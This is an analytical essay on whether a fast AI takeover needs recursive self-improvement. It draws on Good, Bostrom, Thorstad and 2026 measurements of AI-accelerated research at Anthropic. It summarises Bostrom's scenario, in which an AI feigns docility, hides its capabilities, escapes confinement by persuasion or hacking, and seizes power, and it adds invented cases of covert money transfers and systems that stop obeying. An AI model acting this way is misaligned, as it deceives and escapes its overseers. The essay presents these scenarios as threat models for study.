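# Whether fast AI takeover requires recursive self-improvement

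## The standard account of sudden AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over the world's future against human wishes. It could happen gradually over decades, as people hand more and more decisions to machines. In a fast takeover, by contrast, only days to months pass between the first clear danger and the irreversible loss of control, which is less time than a parliament or defence ministry normally needs to agree on a response.

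In the familiar story of a fast takeover, researchers build an AI that is good at AI research. It improves itself, the improved version makes further improvements, and the system soon becomes so capable that no human institution can resist it. Then it seizes power. The middle stage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI more capable and each gain speeds up the next. If this process makes capability accelerate sharply without more human effort, it is usually called an intelligence explosion.

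People who worry about AI disagree about whether a fast takeover needs that middle stage of recursive self-improvement. If it does, then a good argument that AI research cannot speed itself up in this way (because experiments take time, say, or because new ideas get harder to find) is also a good argument against sudden takeover, and a government that wants early warning can concentrate on a handful of AI companies and watch for machines taking over the research. But if a fast takeover could instead come from a large stock of spare computers, millions of copies of one system, or a system already beyond human ability when its developers first run it, then the argument against self-improvement is much weaker evidence against sudden takeover, and the government is watching too few places. Self-improvement might also not be enough for takeover, since an AI project could improve its systems explosively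 and still fail because its rivals were only a few weeks behind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the classic picture of a single system racing past the rest of the world. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the ways people use that word, he proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism and later suggested that it was not necessary. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading-group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, lays out the book's argument for a rapid rise past human level in ten steps, though the person who wrote down the steps does not think the argument holds.

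### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

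The argument depends on repeated improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this explicit when he restates it in *The Singularity*, saying that each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. One round of improvement would give a somewhat better machine. An explosion requires many rounds, none of them much harder than the last, and Good did not estimate how much harder each round would be. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's paragraph but ends by presenting the subject as an open problem, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

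Good's argument also stops well short of takeover. The proviso about docility hints at trouble, but he did not explain in that passage how a very clever machine would take control. If anything, he was enthusiastic about such machines, and he opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early.

### Bostrom's four phases

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a takeover scenario to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He asks the reader to imagine a machine superintelligence that wants to seize power in a world where it does not yet have peers. He first considers whether it could succeed, and describes a takeover in four phases. He leaves the question of how it might come to want power to the following chapter.

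Bostrom calls the opening phase *pre-criticality*. Scientists build a seed AI, a system able to improve its own intelligence. At first the programmers do most of the work of improving it, but the system does more as it grows more capable, until it is better at designing AI than they are.

That ability starts the *recursive self-improvement* phase. Each time the AI improves itself, it also gets better at making improvements, so its capability rises rapidly. Bostrom uses "superpower" for a strategically important skill at which a system excels, and he lists six: amplifying intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing economic value. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading-group guide, he counts a skill as a superpower only if the system substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at it. In the scenario, the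 AI first becomes skilled at amplifying intelligence, then uses that skill to acquire the other five superpowers. By the end of the phase, the system is strongly superintelligent, with an intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined.

With this full set of abilities, the AI begins *covert preparation*. It makes a long-term plan and hides how far it has developed, perhaps by pretending to be cooperative and docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades its keepers to let it out or hacks its way out. It then gathers money, computers and some means of acting in the physical world, such as hijacked robots and laboratories or people it has hired or persuaded. The phase lasts until the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy.

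The next phase is *overt implementation*. Bostrom imagines that the AI might begin with a strike to eliminate humans and any automatic systems that could oppose it, using a weapon it had designed and spread in secret. An AI sure of its own safety might not attack anyone, and people might instead die because its construction projects cover the Earth's surface within days or weeks. He also mentions less exotic means, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets and hacking existing weapons, though he thinks these might be needlessly slow. He warns readers against fixating on the details.

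Only one of the four phases consists of self-improvement, and the later phases depend on the AI's abilities, however it acquired them. A system that had the same abilities when it left training could begin covert preparation at once, and the rest of the scenario would go as before. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, supports this. On the map, the claim that intelligent systems can improve themselves and the existence of several other technological paths to superintelligence both support the conclusion that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. The takeover step rests on different premises: that a superintelligence would have the means to take control of the Earth's resources, that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to acquire resources.

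The numbered phases overlap. In Bostrom's account, the AI also grows more capable during covert preparation, as it spreads over the internet to more hardware. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, lists likely features of a takeover by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) in no fixed order. One entry is "self-improvement and hardware acquisition", alongside covert action, manipulation, scientific research, fast-replicating machinery or microbes, and unforeseen events. On that list, self-improvement is something an already superintelligent system would probably also do, a weaker role than in Bostrom's sequence.

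One objection applies to the whole sequence. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans their dominance, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that the machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a fair doubt about superintelligence in general, but it does little to settle whether self-improvement is necessary, since it applies equally to a superintelligence produced in any other way.

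### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it, though people often use the term as if it meant takeover. In Bostrom's account, it starts when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country, and ends when the machine reaches strong superintelligence. He places the "crossover" between these points, and after it the system's own work contributes most of its further improvement. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.

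Other writers use the same term for different measures. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord accept two endpoints: AI that far exceeds us in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff that is slow by this test could still be the most abrupt economic change in history. People also confuse slow takeoff with smooth takeoff. The online post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner in calendar time, because AI contributes to AI development throughout.

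According to that post, people have wasted a lot of time talking past each other over this, which seems plausible. Stating each time what is growing and in what units would fix the problem.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. Having such an advantage is not the same as taking over, and Bostrom treats whether a project would use it as a separate question. In his account, the chance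 that any project gains one depends largely on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next.

### Two speeds

Takeoff and takeover each have a speed, and either can be fast while the other is slow. Two invented cases show how.

A fast AI takeoff could lead to a slow takeover. In a hypothetical case, a company's model goes from the level of a good engineer to far beyond any human in three weeks. In the fourth week, staff catch it moving money into accounts they did not open, and they publish what they found. But hospitals and ports already depend on the company's systems, courts spend years deciding who is liable, and countries that ban the model lose business to countries that do not. The model also needs factories, which take time to build. Eleven years pass before no one can shut it down.

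A fast takeover could follow a slow takeoff. In a hypothetical country, AI improves by small steps over fifteen years. At each step people know roughly what the systems can do and trust them with a little more, first the scheduling of the power grid, then payments, then most of the army's drones. One Friday night the systems stop obeying, and by Monday nobody can take back control of any of these.

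Neither case is evidence about what is likely, but they show that a forecast of takeoff speed bears on takeover speed only with a further premise. In Bostrom's scenario, that premise is that a system vastly more intelligent than humanity could also act much faster. MIRI defends a similar premise with an example from nature. Algae are in effect solar-powered, self-replicating factories whose population can double in less than a day, so physics allows machinery to grow at that rate, and human engineering is nowhere near the limit. The example shows what physics allows, but not how long the design work and failed experiments would take, and that would determine whether a takeover took a week or several years.

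A takeover's speed is measured from when the danger first becomes clear, so an AI that hid its intentions for three years and then struck in a single day would have carried out a fast takeover despite its slow preparation. People could run out of time because capability grew too fast for them to follow or because they discovered the danger late.

How quickly an AI could take over may also affect whether it tries. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* uses the example of an AI whose task is to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world would not help with that task if the takeover took longer than five minutes. An AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to take over and then use the power, and the faster it could do both, the less far ahead it needs to care.

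### What "requires" can mean

Read strictly, the claim that fast takeover requires recursive self-improvement means that fast takeover is logically impossible without it. One coherent counterexample, however improbable, is enough to refute this. Bostrom, the most famous proponent of the four phases, does not hold the strict reading and provides such a counterexample. He says explicitly that skill at amplifying intelligence is not the only way for a system to become a full superintelligence. A system that was brilliant at strategy but had no special gift for AI design might arrange for human programmers and computer scientists to focus on improving it.

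On a more interesting reading, takeover without self-improvement is possible but would take years, because nothing else raises capability quickly enough to leave people without time to respond. A coherent story is no longer enough to refute the claim. The critic has to identify another mechanism and give reasons to think it would raise capability fast enough, or else show that a takeover can be sudden without a sudden rise in capability, as in the invented case of the obedient country.

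Someone who calls self-improvement necessary might also mean only that it is the most likely route. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a fast takeover at 10%, with eight of those ten percentage points involving an intelligence explosion. She can accept that spare hardware or mass copying could also lead to a fast takeover and still think AI companies' research departments are the most important place to watch. To change her mind, a critic has to change her estimate of how likely each route is. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether self-improvement is "necessary" comes from one person making a claim about probability and another responding with a possible exception.

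The converse question is whether rapid self-improvement is sufficient for takeover. An ordinary coup shows the difference between sufficient and necessary conditions. Bribing a capital's whole garrison may be enough for a general to seize the city, but it is not necessary, since he could also storm it. He does need some people in the city who will obey him, but having them is far from enough. Self-improvement could be like the bribe, the followers, or neither.

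*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, shows how forecasters' scenarios differ. Yudkowsky's scenario combines an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity in which one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, and a decisive strategic advantage for that project. Christiano's has only the explosion. The scenarios of Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about how a small lead could become a commanding one, have the explosion and the decisive advantage but no discontinuity. If Christiano's scenario is possible, an intelligence explosion does not guarantee that anyone gains a decisive advantage.

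### Training, inference and the pace of progress

The AI systems that now make the question pressing differ from the seed AI in Bostrom's 2014 scenario. The leading models are neural networks, which fits Good's expectation that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Developers train a model by having computers adjust its weights, an enormous number of numerical settings, until the network does well on its training material. For the largest models this takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Each running copy is an instance, and a developer can run a great many instances of one model at once, all with the same weights.

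A model's weights normally stay fixed during inference. The model can keep notes, use tools and write programs while it runs, but somebody or something has to train it further or train a successor to produce a more capable model, which takes chips and time.

Progress from one model to the next has been quick. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found that its method had overstated recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could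 not reliably measure anything longer. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, when it released the test in March 2026. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave that model a score of 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

These figures measure skill at set tasks, not how much power people have given the systems. They also do not separate AI's contribution to its own progress from the contributions of human researchers and bigger computers. The idea of a seed AI that rewrites itself does not fit current models well, because their weights stay fixed while they run. The nearest present-day equivalent is many instances of a model working as AI researchers, writing code and running experiments to produce a new, better model.

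## What counts as recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things, from a program that rewrites itself to a company whose engineers use AI to build a better model. Whether a fast takeover requires it depends heavily on the definition. A fast takeover very probably doesn't require a program that rewrites itself, because today's leading AI systems do not improve that way and could still become dangerous. It does require recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense, but only because almost every advanced AI from now on will be developed with some help from earlier AI.

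### Definitions from narrow to inclusive

Yudkowsky's seed AI is the narrow case of recursive self-improvement. It understands the purpose and structure of its own source code and can rewrite that code without losing its original goals. In one of his examples, programmers give an AI what looks like an ordinary programming problem, finding a better way to store and retrieve associations. The AI stores its own memories by some such method, so if it finds a better one, it can add it to its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

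Yudkowsky disagreed with the common claim that humanity already undergoes recursive self-improvement. Agriculture freed some people to become inventors, and science taught people how to make discoveries, but neither changed the wiring of the brain. A seed AI would change the equivalent of that wiring, and he expected this to make a great difference in practice.

An AI could also build a successor that is better at building successors, without modifying itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term this way in *When AI builds itself*, for an AI capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. Journalists' definitions differ on how much human help is allowed. Ghaffary's, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, allows "little to no help from humans", while The Indian Express'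 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* rules out human intervention. A laboratory where two people approved each training run and machines did everything else would meet only Ghaffary's definition.

The inclusive definition does not require the AI to work autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" "very inclusively", even for cases where "humans are still doing almost all of the work". The AI may be improving its own files or building a new system. The gains may grow explosively, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or quickly taper off. By this definition, recursive self-improvement had begun by 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods of training neural networks.

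That broad definition suits a paper that needs one term for every way the process could go before it turns to the most explosive ones, but it is much less suitable for a claim about what takeover requires. Still, there is a good reason not to require full autonomy either. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. If a hundred people with AI assistants can do five years of research in one, society has less time to respond, even if a human approves every experiment.

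### Seed AI and deep learning

Yudkowsky's seed AI had source code that a clever enough reader could understand. Nobody wrote the weights of a modern neural network, and they do not divide into labelled parts as good software does. An AI looking for a flaw in its own weights would be roughly in the position of a surgeon looking for the neurons behind a bad habit. Early descriptions of seed AI gave neural networks as an example of a design that would have a harder time improving itself.

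A seed AI might complete a round of self-improvement in minutes, but a developer that trains a successor each time needs weeks or months and a lot of money. The cost may also rise steeply if each further gain in ability takes a larger training run than the last. So anyone who expected a sudden takeoff because of seed AI should have become less confident once deep learning became the dominant method. Many people seem to have stayed just as confident, which is some reason to doubt their reasoning.

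One reply is that an AI can improve on its weights without understanding them, by working on the programs that train the next model, which people wrote and AI can read. Anthropic tests something close to this whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is small and Anthropic sets the goal in advance, but building the next Claude requires the same skill.

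The loop may also be quicker than the objection assumes. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each model helped to build the next, each cycle took a month or two, though the finishing dates do not show whether this happened or how long each training run lasted. At that pace there could be six or more cycles in a year, which is too slow for a takeoff in hours but fast enough for one in months.

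Future AI may understand neural networks well enough to edit them directly, which would make seed AI possible. But such an AI would have to be far better than today's researchers at a very hard scientific problem, and it would probably be dangerous before it changed any weights. Self-improvement in the narrow sense therefore seems more likely to come after the first dangerous system than to help produce it.

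Yudkowsky had said all along that self-rewriting was only one of his reasons to expect an abrupt takeoff. Another was that human intelligence broke sharply with what came before, even though our ancestors did not redesign their own brains. So he could consistently give up seed AI and still expect a sudden takeoff, provided that his other reasons are strong enough without it.

I think the objection succeeds against the narrow sense but is much weaker against the idea of AI building its successors, where the dispute is about how fast costs rise.

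### Hard cases

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is not an example of recursive self-improvement. It passed the best human players after about three days of self-play, and each gain did help with the next, because a better player produced better games to learn from. But it improved only at Go. People wrote its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, and the program got no better at designing Go programs. Its speed is also weak evidence about how fast general ability could improve, because every game of Go ends with a clear winner to learn from, and most of what people do has no such clear result.

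An AI that acquires more chips can run faster or do more at once, but its design has not improved. This does not count as recursive self-improvement unless the AI uses the chips to develop a better design. Anthropic's policy on AI research similarly distinguishes speed-ups due to AI's work from those due to more computing power.

An AI that only copies itself does not count as recursively self-improving, because a million copies can do far more than one but no copy is more capable than the original. But suppose the copies do AI research and find a way to run the model with half the compute. The same chips can then run twice as many copies, which look for further efficiency gains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from growth in intelligence. It counts as recursive self-improvement because AI's work increases what AI can do and each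 gain speeds up the next, even if no single copy becomes more intelligent.

**An AI that learns during a long task.** An agent that spends three days on a fault in a large program may keep notes and write small tools, and so work faster by the third day. Yudkowsky distinguished what a mind knows, including what it knows about making discoveries, from the algorithms it thinks with. Notes add to the agent's knowledge but do not change its algorithms. The speedup does not count as recursive self-improvement if it ends with the task. It would begin to count if the agent rewrote the instructions and tools that all later instances use, and those instances became better at rewriting them. Instructions and tools are text that a model can read and change, so rewriting them is the nearest thing to seed AI that current systems allow.

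Some of the model-written code that engineers ship runs a billing page and doesn't make AI more capable, but some of it trains the next model, which counts as recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense. To meet a stricter standard, the next model would have to speed up AI development further, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure whether it does.

### The sense that makes the claim worth arguing about

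In the inclusive sense, the claim that fast takeover requires recursive self-improvement is trivially true, because any leading model trained in the 2030s will probably depend on programs, data and perhaps chip designs that earlier models helped to produce. The claim is compatible with both a single system racing ahead in a week and AI improving gradually for thirty years, so it does not help to decide between these forecasts.

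The ambiguity also misleads people about the present. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement. Both companies could be describing the same situation. A reader who assumes the wrong definition could conclude from Google's remark that an intelligence explosion has started, or from Anthropic's that AI is not yet speeding up AI research.

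From here on, "recursive self-improvement" without a qualifier means what it does in the standard account, in which AI does the work of improving AI and each gain speeds up the next. The AI may change itself or build a successor, and a few people may still choose the goals. "The narrow sense" refers to an AI that rewrites its own design, and "the inclusive sense" to any contribution by AI to AI research.

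The timing of self-improvement also matters. Suppose a company would produce a dangerous model in 2036 using human researchers alone, or in 2031 with AI's help, and that either way the model hides its intentions and then seizes power within a week. Self-improvement brings the danger forward by five years, which might have been useful for building defences, but the takeover is equally fast without it. Now suppose AI systems doing the research take a model from harmless to capable of taking over in six weeks, where people would have needed ten years and seen many warnings on the way. Here the takeover is fast because of self-improvement. The claim to test is that fast takeovers must be like this second case, in which rapid self-improvement shortly before the seizure of power leaves people short of time.

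### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

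Writing code is also just one part of research. If it takes half of a project's time, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double the project's speed, because the experiments would still have to run and somebody would still have to decide which ones were worth running.

Anthropic thinks people's largest remaining advantage over AI is in choosing what to work on. In one test, it collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that newer models do better than older ones on the same cases. It does not show that Claude has better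 judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

Sceptics may reply that this judgement matters most. Anthropic answers that brilliant new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This seems right about recent years, but it is harder to know whether it would remain true after AI had used up the easier fixes.

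In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D (research and development) Automation Index, a prototype for directly measuring how work is divided between people and AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

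The rise in the index shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster the work gets done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI output carries a risk.

OpenAI made a comparable announcement in September. By its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This is self-improvement in the inclusive sense. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can itself advance deep learning.

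### Is AI research speeding up?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

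Three months later, on 5 November, METR cast doubt on that judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks' work with access to staff, training data and the scores of unreleased models.

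METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports that the scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for other uncertainties, and its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. On a simple reading, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

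In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. The gap between twelve and 1.9 is not surprising, since a person can work much faster on the parts of a project that AI handles well and still wait for experiments on the rest. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

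The benchmark estimate also has weaknesses. It measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on these. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Outsiders can do little to settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and points out that METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

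The finding went against what some well-informed people expected. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He adds that outsiders could miss the acceleration because, with public models alone, one can argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

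Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to speed up the next, so a speed-up of 1.9 does not qualify by itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the chart of Anthropic's scores as a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A single large boost to researchers from AI would make the line steeper once, after which it would stay straight, while compounding gains would keep making it steeper. A year of scores from a handful of models is limited evidence for distinguishing the two. Anthropic's successive estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and METR's figure is 1.9, but at least part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data.

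METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time and saw no significant bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's most alarming conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, explicitly depends on the acceleration compounding. On the public evidence, Anthropic has self-improvement in the inclusive sense but not the narrow one. In the sense that matters for takeover, AI now does a large part of the work, and it is plausible but unproven that each gain is speeding up the next.

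According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Engineers could keep using older models in the meantime, so such a rule would slow the feedback loop between successive models without ending AI's part in the research.

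## What self-improvement contributes to the argument for takeover

Recursive self-improvement plays four roles in the standard account of AI takeover, and critics often argue against one as if that also ruled out the others.

Recursive self-improvement supports four claims in the argument for takeover. The first is that AI will end up far more capable than people. An AI that people designed and trained on their own writing might stop near human level, but if AIs can improve AIs, there is reason to expect them to go further. The second is that AI could go from human level to far beyond it before anyone reacts. The third is that one system will pull ahead of all the others, because a project whose AI speeds up its own research might turn a lead of a few weeks into an overwhelming one. The fourth is that people would get only one chance to make AI safe. If a system goes from harmless to unstoppable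 within days, nobody can see it fail at an intermediate stage and learn from the failure.

Arguments for takeover use self-improvement to explain why AI would surpass people, why it would do so quickly, why one developer would be far ahead, and why people would get little useful warning. These outcomes can occur separately. AI could overtake people in one field after another over sixty years. One company could stay far ahead because it owned the only factory for some essential chip. An AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning would deprive people of useful warnings however slowly it had developed. Anyone who claims that the case for takeover needs self-improvement ought to say which of these outcomes it is needed to explain, but people rarely do.

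### Bostrom's growth equation

For speed, Bostrom offers an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines optimization power as the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, whether it comes from people or from the AI. It defines recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point from its current level. If a team puts in 200 units of effort a month and each point takes 20 units, the system gains ten points a month.

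The equation is true by definition, so the dispute is about how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise because human-level AI attracts money and researchers, and because past the crossover the AI itself does most of the work of improving it. The crossover may be further off than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the change saves them 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to do nearly all of its maker's work before making it 10% faster speeds up the next improvement by close to 10%.

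Suppose an AI has already reached an intelligence score of 100. Outside researchers supply 100 units of effort a month, and the AI supplies as many units as its score, so at the start it does half of the work. Raising the score by one point takes 26 units, so the score rises by about 7.7 points in the first month. Its growth after that depends on how much effort each further point takes.

| As the score rises, the cost of the next point | Score doubles | Score grows tenfold | Score grows a thousandfold |
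|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 15.5 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |

The rows are the equations dS/dt = (1 + S)/(26S), dS/dt = (1 + S)/26 and dS/dt = S(1 + S)/26, where S is the score divided by its starting value and t is time in months.

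If each point always takes the same amount of work, a smarter AI does more work and gains more points each month, so its score grows exponentially. If the work per point rises in step with the score, it offsets the extra work the AI can do. The monthly gain then settles at about four points, which is linear growth. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) works out general versions of both cases and concludes that there would be no explosion if recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, rises.

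The bottom row is Bostrom's own model. A starting cost of 26 roughly reproduces the figures that Thorstad reports from it: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the model must break down before then. It matters a great deal whether that happens at twice human ability or at a thousand times, and we can't work out which from the equation.

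The rows are hard to tell apart early on because the score doubles within seven to sixteen months in all of them. A company that watched this happen would know little about whether a tenfold gain was one year away or fifteen. Anthropic and METR are in roughly this position with their year of benchmark scores. Another problem, as Benthall points out, is that Bostrom supplies no units. The points in this example are invented, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one system to be a thousand times as intelligent as another.

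### How long the growth could last

Bostrom argued that computer systems had been doubling in capacity roughly every 18 months, and that if the effort behind this was about constant, each gain must have made the next one easier. He therefore expected improvement to keep getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money, while the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. On Thorstad's reading of the record, the effort needed for each gain in intelligence has been rising.

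Thorstad expects each new advance to take more and more research, because the easiest ideas are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Using AI researchers would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. Thorstad also thinks that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole self-improvement loop, that hardware is running into physical limits, and that very fast growth seldom lasts. A model published in 1960, for example, projected an infinite human population by 2026, but population growth slowed.

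Chalmers gave a different argument for sustained growth, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, though he was not very different from an average person, who designs nothing of the kind. As Thorstad replies, this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without designing anything.

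Benthall argues that self-improvement must reach a limit, at least for prediction, which he regards as part of nearly every skill useful to a dangerous AI. An ideal reasoner can get better at prediction in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but any sensible way of choosing them is already a form of learning from data. Or it can get more data, which requires interacting with the world.

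This is a decent argument against an AI that rewrites its own code in isolation, which is the narrow sense of self-improvement. It is much weaker against AI systems that work in a laboratory, where they run experiments, generate training data and use the company's chip budget. Benthall grants that hardware and data are different, and only suggests that they would get harder to acquire as the system grew.

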